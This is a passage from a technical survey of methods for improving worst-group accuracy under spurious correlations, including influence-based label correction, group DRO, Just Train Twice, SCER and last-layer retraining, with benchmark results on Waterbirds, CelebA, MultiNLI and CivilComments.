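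Random flips make about the same proportion of labels wrong in every group, so that proportion can't explain the difference between groups, but the number of correct labels can. If 10% of labels are wrong, a group of 10,000 still has about 9,000 correct ones, while a group of 200 has about 180. Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels did not remove the difference. In one experiment, they kept the majority's calibration steady until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but the minority's calibration was sensitive to even low rates of wrong labels.

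Label errors in the test set are also a problem. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the test labels in an income task, the measured calibration error changed by at least 20%, although the model was the same. A gap found in an audit can therefore come partly from errors in the test labels.

To find the wrong labels, researchers adapted influence functions, which estimate how the trained weights would change if one training example counted slightly more. Their version estimates how changing a training label would affect a group's calibration error. They flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels, ranked the examples by these estimates, and checked how many of the top 50 had flipped labels. The new ranking found 10% to 40% more flipped labels than the alternatives. Ranking by training loss worked badly, probably because the models had memorized some of the wrong labels and so had a low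 loss on them.

A developer who finds a suspicious example can correct its label or remove it. Adebayo and colleagues tested correction on data in which 20% of the labels had been flipped. They reversed the labels of the top-ranked 20% of examples and trained the model briefly on the result. Calibration improved for every group, with the largest improvement in the smallest group.

Correcting labels requires a more accurate ranking than removing examples does. Suppose that 20 of 100 labels are wrong and the developer picks 20 examples, 10 of which are mislabeled. Reversing all 20 labels fixes 10 errors and creates 10 new ones, leaving 20 wrong labels. Removing the 20 examples leaves 10 wrong labels among 80, or 12.5%. However, removal also discards 10 correctly labeled examples, which may be too many to lose from a small group.

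Wrong labels can also do more damage than missing examples. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that removing about 250 well-chosen training images would make a network misclassify a typical CIFAR-10 test image. Mislabelling 35 well-chosen images had the same effect. However, all these experiments used artificial errors, and Adebayo and colleagues note that real errors may be less harmful.

### When contributions do not add up

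D3M adds up the contributions of individual examples, which assumes that the effect of removing one example does not depend on which others have been removed. Near-duplicates violate this assumption. If the training set contains two copies of a mislabelled photograph, removing only one changes little because the other remains. Both copies therefore get scores near zero, even though removing both could correct an error.

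Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for pairs of examples. Let $f$ be a loss that we want to lower, such as the loss on a validation set, and let $N$ be the number of training examples. Let $u_S$ be the sum, over the removed examples, of the estimated shift in the weights from removing each one, multiplied by $N$. The change in $f$ is then roughly

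$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_S^\top H_f\, u_S,$$

where $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. The first part is the usual sum of individual effects. The second contains a product for every pair of removed examples, so it grows with the square of their number when they are alike.

Suppose that removing one example lowers the loss by 0.0001, and that the pair term adds $0.00000001\,n^2$ to the loss when $n$ similar examples are removed. A simple sum of the individual effects predicts that removing 10,000 examples would lower the loss by 1. With the pair term, the loss falls by at most 0.25, after 5,000 removals, and returns to its starting value after 10,000. Diminishing returns of this kind could explain why D3M's rule removes slightly too many examples.

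The formula doesn't apply exactly to D3M. D3M adds up margins, and in TRAK's linear approximation the margin has no second derivative, so the pair term would be zero. Diminishing returns reappear once we convert margins to losses, because a larger margin hardly reduces the loss on an example the model already gets right. The formula still adds up the shifts in the weights, so it only partly corrects the problem with duplicates.

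Heo and colleagues tested the pair term on deliberately difficult cases, removing groups of similar examples and retraining, with six combinations of dataset and model. The pair term improved the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects in all six, by up to 0.67. TRAK did about as well as the ordinary sum of influences, which had almost no correlation with the actual effects on the harder combinations.

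These results look much worse than the correlation of 0.96 that Ilyas and colleagues reported for chosen removals. But they computed their datamodels by retraining on hundreds of thousands of subsets, whereas TRAK estimates contributions from gradients, and they did not select the removed groups for being alike. D3M is closer to the difficult case because it relies on TRAK and removes about a fifth of CelebA-Age, including many photographs that resemble each other. Its reported accuracies are still valid, because Jain and colleagues retrained the model and measured them, but the sum is a doubtful way to predict the size of the improvement or to decide how much to remove without retraining.

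Ignoring interactions can be more harmful when a developer selects examples to keep. Heo and colleagues chose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, and tested it on seven tasks. Selecting the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for random selection. Including the pair term raised the average to 66.9. In smaller experiments on images, the examples with the highest individual influence came from only a few classes. The tasks measured overall performance, so they don't show the effect on a small group. But a selection that leaves out whole classes could easily leave out a small group too.

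The pair term also makes some combinations of examples more valuable than others. Heo and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, two similar examples with the same label are partly redundant, while two similar examples with different labels are worth more together than the sum of their separate effects. Photographs of a waterbird and a landbird in the same forest have this extra value, because the classifier can't use the background to tell them apart. Scoring each photograph separately misses this benefit.

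### Learning a weight for every example

Instead of removing examples once, a developer can adjust their weights in small steps and recalculate the influences after each step. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, do this for a network's last layer:

1. Set aside part of the training set, such as 10%, and train the whole network on the rest in the standard way.
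2. Split the validation set, which has group labels, into a target half and a selection half.
3. Fit the last layer on the examples set aside, which all start with equal weight.
4. Measure the loss of each group in the target half, and estimate how increasing the weight of each example would change it.
5. Raise the weights of examples that help the groups with high losses, lower the weights of those that hurt them, and return to step 3.
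6. After many rounds, keep the last layer that did best on the worst group in the selection half.

If $L_g$ is the loss on group $g$ and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, the estimate in step 4 is

$$-\nabla L_g^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. It is exact for a very small change in an example's weight, because a last layer with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution. Adding up the estimates is also safer than in D3M, since each round makes only a small change before the next calculation.

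Qiao and colleagues compared the method with ordinary last-layer retraining on balanced validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent and uses the finer, 16-group version of CivilComments.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining, balanced data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 81.5 |
| Learned weights without $H$ | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 79.4 |
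| Learned weights | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 82.5 |

The learned weights helped on MultiNLI and CivilComments but not on Waterbirds or CelebA. The matrix $H$ accounts for how the other examples already affect the last layer, and leaving it out lowered the average by 3.1 points.

The best-performing weights gave the groups unequal totals, consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that unequal mixes can do well. Weights also varied widely within groups. On Waterbirds, the five images with the highest weights were all birds on the wrong background. One of these backgrounds mixed land and water, and the image seemed to be annotated with the wrong group. Group balancing would have relied on that annotation, whereas this method used no group labels for the examples it weighted.

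The method also works well when some labels are wrong. When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the class labels in the set-aside data, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On Waterbirds, the method gave almost all the mislabelled exceptions weights close to zero, in effect removing them. The labels in the target half remained correct, however, and Qiao and colleagues suggest spending a limited annotation budget on that half first.

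They also found that the target and selection halves have to be separate. On CelebA, using the same images for both led to overfitting, even though the last layer was never trained directly on those images. The same could happen in D3M if a developer chooses how many examples to remove using the validation images that produced the scores.

Learning the weights lowered average accuracy. It also can't improve the features the earlier layers have learned, because only the last layer changes. It is still unknown whether such weights would help when training a whole network, since reweighting may lose its effect once a network can fit every example.

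## Changing the training procedure

Group DRO assigns one weight to each group, rather than one to each example, and shifts weight towards the groups with high losses during training. Because it trains the whole network this way, it has the same problem as reweighting when the network can fit every example.

### Group DRO

Group DRO looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest average training loss. If $\hat L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on the training examples of group $g$, the objective is

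$$\min_\theta \max_g \hat L_g(\theta).$$

The obvious method is to train on whichever group is worst at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of that kind unstable. They rewrote the objective with a list of group weights $q_g$ that are never negative and add up to 1:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g \hat L_g(\theta).$$

The two objectives are equal, because the largest possible weighted average puts all the weight on the worst group. The group weights can now change gradually. When each batch contains examples of every group, one round of training goes like this:

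1. Measure the loss $L_g$ of each group.
2. Multiply each group weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

The table works through this with invented losses for three groups and $\eta = 1$.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
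| Loss | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Weight times $e^{\text{loss}}$ | 0.407 | 0.550 | 1.494 |
| New weight | 0.166 | 0.224 | 0.610 |
| Loss after the network has changed | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Next weight | 0.207 | 0.229 | 0.564 |

With 61% of the weight on group C, the gradient step mostly lowers C's loss. Suppose C's loss falls to 0.5 while A's rises to 0.8. C's weight then drops but is still the largest, because the weights reflect all the losses so far. The default step size is 0.01, so it would take 100 updates at the original losses to reach the weights that the table shows after one.

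Sagawa and colleagues prove that the method converges for convex losses, which have no local minima worse than the global minimum. Neural network losses aren't convex, but the method still trained the networks without trouble and took less than 5% longer than standard training for the same number of epochs.

Unlike ordinary reweighting, which sets the weights by group size, group DRO can find models that no fixed weights would produce. Suppose there are two groups and only three possible models, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). Whatever the weights, one of the first two models has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so reweighting never chooses the third. Group DRO chooses the third because its worst-group loss is 0.6, compared with 1 for the other two. With convex losses, some set of fixed weights always gives the same model as group DRO, but finding those weights is as hard as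 solving the group DRO problem.

### What happens when the network fits every example

If a network's average training loss is zero, the loss of every group is zero too. The network is then optimal for both standard training and group DRO, even if it does badly on new examples. The group weights also have little effect once the losses are close to zero. At a loss of 0.001 and a step size of 0.01, an update multiplies a group's weight by only 1.00001, and the gradients that the weights scale are almost zero.

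Sagawa and colleagues showed that group DRO works again if something stops the network from fitting every training example. They tried raising the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Separately, they tried stopping training early, after one epoch for images and three for text. The table gives their 2019 worst-group test accuracies in percent, with standard training before the slash and group DRO after it.

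| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, long training | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | not reported |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

When a network can't fit all the training data, standard training gives up accuracy on the small groups, because they hardly affect the average. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, standard training's worst-group accuracy was 35.7% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. This is why regularization made standard training worse and group DRO better. With early stopping, group DRO's average test accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than that of standard training.

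Group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds in the top row, although Sagawa and colleagues say it brought no improvement there. The gain may have come from the group weights influencing what the network learned before the losses reached zero. A stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI, so the right kind of regularization depends on the model and the task.

Even a strong penalty left a large gap between training and test accuracy for small groups. On Waterbirds it was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss, with $n_g$ as the number of training examples in the group:

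$$\hat L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

At $C = 2$, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The network has to reach a lower training loss on the small group before group DRO shifts weight to the others. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

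After a wider search over settings, the final worst-group accuracies were 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, which gave the search an advantage that most developers would lack. A validation set of the same size drawn at random from the training mix would contain about 14, so each image would change the group's measured accuracy by about 7 points. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this would make tuning noisier.

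### What group DRO needs from the data

*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) points out that group DRO needs a group label for every training example and can overfit small groups. The labels don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether a person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO had the right groups and 37.8% for standard training with the same penalty. But lipstick is closely correlated with gender in these photographs, and an attribute that nobody thought to record may have no such substitute.

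Group DRO also requires groups that don't overlap. Because CivilComments has 16 overlapping groups, Liu and colleagues had to run group DRO on a coarser version with four groups and measure the result on the original 16.

Unavoidable errors are another difficulty. If one group's outcomes are so noisy that its loss can't go below 0.6, the maximum group loss is at least 0.6, however low the other groups' losses are. Lowering another group's loss from 0.5 to 0.1 then doesn't improve the objective. Giving the noisy group more weight doesn't help it either, because it needs better measurements.

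Group DRO also doesn't add any examples, so a group with 56 examples still has only 56, however much weight they get. This matters less on Waterbirds than one might expect, because the network can learn what waterbirds look like from the 1,057 on water. It needs the 56 waterbirds on land mainly as evidence that a land background doesn't make a bird a landbird. But a network could not learn from images of men how a disease looks in women if the signs differ.

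### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice trains a first network briefly and uses the examples it misclassifies, called the error set, in place of group labels on the training set. It then trains a second network on a dataset in which those examples appear many times.

On Waterbirds, the best settings were 60 epochs for the first run and 100 copies of each misclassified example. On CelebA they were 1 epoch and 50 copies, and on both text datasets 2 epochs and 6 copies. The first run has to be long enough to learn the spurious attribute but too short to memorize the exceptions. If it fitted every example, there would be no misclassified examples to copy, and the second run would be standard training.

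Liu and colleagues checked what the error set contained by using the training set's group labels, which were not available to the method itself. "Worst group" here means the group with the lowest test accuracy under standard training.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of training set | Worst group's share of error set | Part of worst group in error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
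| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

The first run's error set included most of the worst group every time, but it also included many other examples. On Waterbirds, the error set contained about 257 images. Of these, 49 were waterbirds on land and about 70 were landbirds on water. More than half were ordinary waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class.

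When Liu and colleagues left these ordinary waterbirds out of the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. We can see why from the estimated group sizes after copying, which are about 4,900 waterbirds on land, 3,900 landbirds on land, 14,500 waterbirds on water and 7,000 landbirds on water. The odds that a bird is a waterbird are about 360 times as high on water as on land in the original data, but only about 1.6 times as high in the enlarged data. Without the extra waterbirds on water, the correlation would have reversed, and a water background would have predicted a landbird.

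On this dataset, Just Train Twice works mostly by roughly balancing the groups, and the specific images it copies hardly matter. When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

On CivilComments, the first model's mistakes depended on the label rather than the spurious attribute. Toxic comments about every identity were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training set, and non-toxic ones were less than a tenth as common. The first model had evidently called almost everything non-toxic, so copying the comments it got wrong amounted to giving the toxic class more weight. That was enough here because the worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians. The method would be the wrong remedy for a filter that flags harmless comments about a minority, because it would copy few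 of those comments.

The first model's errors matched the worst group least closely on MultiNLI. By the figures in the table, it got around 60,000 of the 206,175 sentence pairs wrong, and about 98% of those errors came from outside the worst group. Many were presumably just hard or mislabelled. Just Train Twice closed 48% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO on this dataset, compared with 75% on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA and 95% on CivilComments.

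Just Train Twice also copies mislabelled examples, because a network that predicts their true class is counted as wrong. If annotators had labelled 1% of the landbirds on land in Waterbirds as waterbirds, these 35 birds would probably enter the error set alongside the 49 images that the method is meant to find. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (Chen, 2022) proposes detecting outliers in the training set and removing them before the second run. This matched or beat Just Train Twice, and it removed some annotation errors that the original method would have copied. Removing outliers could also discard correctly labelled examples of a rare group, because they are unusual too.

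Updating the list of mistakes every 10 epochs as the second network learns lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.1%, while updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%. Once the network has learned the copied examples, they drop off the list and lose their extra weight, so frequent updates can make the network swing back and forth between groups.

When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. A small number of group labels was enough to prevent this. With group labels for a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, worst-group accuracy was 86.9%, and with labels for a twentieth it was 76.0%.

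Just Train Twice can't do much for a group that the first model gets right by memorizing it, or for one that is missing from the training data. For a group it does find, the second network sees the same few pictures many times. The 49 pictures of waterbirds on land, for example, each appear 100 times in the enlarged dataset.

### Allowing for shifts within a group

Group DRO guards against changes in how common each group is, but it assumes that each group's training examples are typical of that group. This is doubtful for a small group, whose few examples may all be alike. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) extends group DRO to address this problem. Its ambiguity set, the collection of possible test distributions that the method is designed to handle, has two levels. The groups can occur in any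 proportions, and the examples within each group can shift by a limited amount.

They apply the shifts to the network's representation $z(x)$, because a small change there is more meaningful than a small change in the pixels. With $h$ as the last layer, they minimize

$$\max_q \sum_g q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\Big[\max_{\|z'-z(x)\|\le \varepsilon_g} \ell\big(h(z'),y\big)\Big], \qquad \varepsilon_g = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

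In each round, the method moves every example's representation a step in the direction that raises its loss, and pulls it back if it has moved further than $\varepsilon_g$. It then updates the group weights and the network as group DRO does, using the loss at the shifted point. The radius $\varepsilon_g$ is larger for smaller groups. On Waterbirds, it is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

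To a first approximation, the inner maximum adds to an example's loss $\varepsilon_g$ times the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the representation. If an example has a loss of 0.5, a gradient of length 0.8 and a radius $\varepsilon_g$ of 0.25, its loss counts as about 0.7. The network can lower this total by getting the example right or by becoming less sensitive to small changes in its representation.

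Jo and colleagues built tests in which the smallest group changes between training and testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in the training set but all wore them in the test set. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl such as mallards in the training set and seabirds such as gulls in the test set. In a set of coloured digits, they rotated the test images of one small group by 90 degrees. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

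| Dataset | Group DRO, shifted | Hierarchical, shifted | Group DRO, original | Hierarchical, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 65.9 | 71.8 | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| Waterbirds | 91.7 | 93.7 | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| CelebA | 59.8 | 72.1 | 89.3 | 90.4 |

The method makes little difference on the original datasets, and its one large gain is on the shifted CelebA. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so that result is based on a small number of photographs and is uncertain, even though the standard deviation between runs is only 2 to 3 points. Still, the gain is 12 points, and the four existing methods in the comparison scored between 50.3% and 60.6%.

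Oddly, both methods did better on the shifted Waterbirds than on the original, probably because the original has wrong labels. It labels three landbird species, including the western meadowlark, as waterbirds, and Jo and colleagues corrected these labels in the shifted version. With the same correction and no shift, group DRO reached 94.1% and the new method 95.1%, so the wrong labels may account for much of the models' apparent failure on the worst group.

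The method needs the same group labels as group DRO, plus a value for $\varepsilon$. To choose $\varepsilon$, Jo and colleagues sort each group's examples by their representations, hold out the first and last fifths, and pick the value that does best on the small group's held-out examples. In a group of 56 images, each of these fifths has about 11, which is very few for choosing $\varepsilon$.

Allowing for shifts also doesn't make up for the missing examples. It protects the network only on inputs close to its training examples, and a gull may not be close to any mallard. Even with the allowance, accuracy on CelebA was 18 points lower with the shift than without it.

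### Penalizing the spurious attribute in the representation

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCER, which keeps group DRO's loss and adds a penalty on what the representation contains. SCER calculates the average representation of each group and compares these averages. The difference between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land shows how the background affects the representation, since the label is the same. The difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background shows how the bird affects it. SCER averages the first kind of difference over the classes to get a spurious direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, and the second over the backgrounds to get a core direction $\Delta_{\text{core}}$.

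For a last layer with weights $\beta$, the classifier's reliance on each direction is

$$s = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}}, \qquad c = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{core}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representations. The bottom of each fraction is the standard deviation of the classifier's score, so $s$ measures how far a change of background moves the score compared with its ordinary variation. SCER minimizes

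$$L_{\text{group DRO}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\, s - \lambda_{\text{core}}\, c.$$

The penalty comes from a theorem about normally distributed representations with the same spread in every group. If the training data contain almost no exceptions and the classifier relies on the background in the usual direction, the worst-group error is $\Phi\big(\tfrac12(s-c)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is again the normal distribution function. Suppose the representation has two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first is 2 higher for waterbirds, and the second is 2 higher on water. A classifier that gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.6 has $c = 1.6$ and $s = 1.2$, so its worst-group error is 42%. If it ignored the second number, the error would be 16%.

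The case for SCER rests on its experiments, because the penalty as printed doesn't quite match the theorem. The theorem uses signed differences between the averages, but the method takes the absolute value of each entry, which loses the direction of the change. The method also averages the reliance over the classes. With two classes whose weights are exact opposites, the values cancel, and the penalty is zero however much the classifier relies on the background.

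The most informative experiments use 30,000 coloured digits, and the correlation between colour and label grows stronger with each row. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the best possible accuracy is about 75%. In the last row, one group is missing altogether.

| Examples that follow the correlation | Training images in smallest group | Group DRO, worst group | SCER, worst group |
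|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,002 | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| 90% | 1,469 | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| 95% | 731 | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| 99% | 138 | 38.7% | 56.0% |
| One group missing | 0 | 44.1% | 59.6% |

SCER barely helps when the smallest group has more than a thousand images, and it helps most when group DRO has few images from that group to learn from. At 95%, either half of the penalty alone raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%, and both together raised it to 72.8%. SCER beat group DRO by 2.4 points on CelebA, 0.8 on MultiNLI and 12.6 on Waterbirds, but group DRO's Waterbirds score in that comparison, 78.6%, was far below what Sagawa and colleagues had reported.

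SCER can help with a missing group because it uses information from the other groups. In the last row of the table, one class still appeared in both colours, with 3,000 and 11,751 images, so SCER could measure how colour changes that class's representation and discourage the classifier from using colour for either class. This works if colour affects both classes in the same way, as it should for digits. It would be less reliable for chest X-rays if a disease looked different in women and men.

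The method needs group labels to calculate the averages, although a tool such as EIIL can sometimes supply them automatically. On coloured digits, EIIL's labels agreed with the true groups more than 95% of the time. With these labels, SCER's average accuracy was 72.6% and group DRO's was 68.2%, but the results varied by 5 to 7 points between runs.

SCER also needs at least one class that appears with both values of the attribute. If every waterbird in the training set were on water and every landbird on land, no two groups would share a label, and SCER could not calculate a spurious direction. The training set has 56 waterbirds on land, so SCER can calculate one, but the average of 56 examples is uncertain by about 13% of a standard deviation in each entry of the representation.

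## Changing the weights of a trained model

Group DRO and SCER train the whole network. Deep feature reweighting, the group-balanced form of last-layer retraining, starts from a network that someone has already trained in the standard way and replaces only its last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, describe these steps:

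1. Train a network in the standard way on the skewed training set, without group labels.
2. Remove its last layer, and use the remaining layers to turn each validation example into a list of features.
3. Subsample the validation examples until all the groups are the same size.
4. Fit a new last layer to these examples by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
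5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random selections, and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, the smallest validation groups have 133 images, so each fit uses 532 images to set the weights of 2,048 features. With so few images, removing the penalty lowers worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7%.

| Benchmark | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
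|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These worst-group accuracies are all within about three points of group DRO's, although the method uses group labels only on the validation set. The starting network's worst-group accuracy doesn't have to be high, since refitting raised one Waterbirds network's from 24.1% to 88.0%.

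### What the features contain

Refitting can only help if the features already include the core feature. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against a plain gray background.

| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
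| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Gray background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never trained on an exception recognized the birds well in pictures without a background. A network's output for a picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a land background subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network predicts "landbird". If a new last layer halves the effect of the background, the total is 0.5 and the network correctly predicts "waterbird".

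However, much of this knowledge about birds came from earlier training. All these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet. A last layer fitted to the ImageNet features reached 88.7%, even though those features had never been trained on Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights, refitting the last layer reached only 53.9%. CelebA is better evidence that standard training on skewed data teaches a network the core feature, because refitting there reached 85.0% from random weights, compared with 73.1% for ImageNet features alone.

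In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used refitting to find out what group DRO improves. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they refitted each model's last layer on balanced data, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. Refitting reduced the advantage of specialized training over standard training to at most one or two points on every dataset they tried. Group DRO therefore seems to help mostly by changing how the last layer weights the features. The choice of architecture and pretraining affected the features more than the training method did. With a newer pretrained network, standard training followed by refitting reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA.

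### When the network never learned the core feature

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested harder cases with networks that started from random weights. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a more complex picture in the bottom half. The bottom picture, which determined the label, showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, refitting recovered the core feature almost as well as training without the top digit. When the top digit always matched, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Refitting still worked for the digits and the clothes but failed for the cars and trucks.

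A further test suggests that even the success with clothes owed little to what the network had learned about clothes. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digits alone, then refitted its last layer to classify the bottom pictures. It reached 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles, where guessing gives 50%. The networks trained on both halves with a perfect correlation did about as well as this one on clothes and on vehicles. General features for strokes and edges are apparently enough to tell coats from dresses, but not cars from trucks. The networks trained on both halves had clearly learned more about the bottom half than they needed only for digits, where they reached 99%.

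A network can also learn the core feature in an early layer and lose it in a later one. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore refits a classifier on features selected from all the layers, and significantly improves worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Refitting does not necessarily end a network's reliance on the spurious attribute. In a test on ImageNet photographs with mismatched backgrounds, the original network chose the background's class 14.8% of the time. After Kirichenko and colleagues refitted it on thousands of such photographs, the rate was still 11.2%.

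### Why the balanced examples should be new

A developer could save validation data by refitting the last layer on a balanced part of the training set. On CelebA, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 88.3% when refitting on validation data. But when Kirichenko and colleagues left the images of blond men out of the first stage of training and used them only to refit the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%.

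Memorization explains the difference. After a network has memorized a photograph of a blond man, its features for that photograph no longer resemble its features for a new blond man. A last layer fitted to the features of memorized photographs learns a rule that doesn't carry over to new ones. On Waterbirds, though, leaving out the exceptions made almost no difference (89.9%, compared with 90.2%).

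### Retraining with fewer group labels

Deep feature reweighting needs group labels for the examples it refits on. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tried balancing only the classes. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent and uses the four-group version of CivilComments.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
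|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, classes balanced | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Last layer refitted, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Last layer refitted, classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Last layer refitted, groups balanced | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Class balancing is enough on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA, it gives blond people half of the weight, but only 6% of the blond people in the validation set are men, so blond men still get just 3%. On MultiNLI, the classes are already equal in size, so class balancing changes nothing.

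LaBonte and colleagues then randomly split an ordinary training set, trained a network on 95% of it and refitted the last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. On three of the benchmarks, this beat class-balanced training on all the data by up to 17 points. They called it a "free lunch" because it needs no extra data or labels. Both parts of the training set were equally skewed, and LaBonte and colleagues could not explain the improvement.

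They also proposed a method that needs few class labels on the held-out data. It picks the held-out examples on which the finished network's predictions differ most from those of a copy saved early in training, obtains their labels, and adjusts the last layer on these examples. With less than 3% of the held-out labels, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI. Picking examples at random gave 80.2% and 65.0%, but the random results varied by 4 to 6 points between runs, so it's uncertain how much the selection helps.

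Automatic feature reweighting infers which examples need more weight from the network's own errors. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80% of the training set and refit its last layer on the remaining 20%. Example $i$ gets the weight

$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}},$$

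where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct label, and $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$. The setting $\gamma$ controls how much extra weight badly predicted examples get. At $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with $\hat p_i = 0.05$ counts about 52 times as much as one of the same class with $\hat p_i = 0.95$. At $\gamma = 0$, only class balancing remains. A penalty also keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

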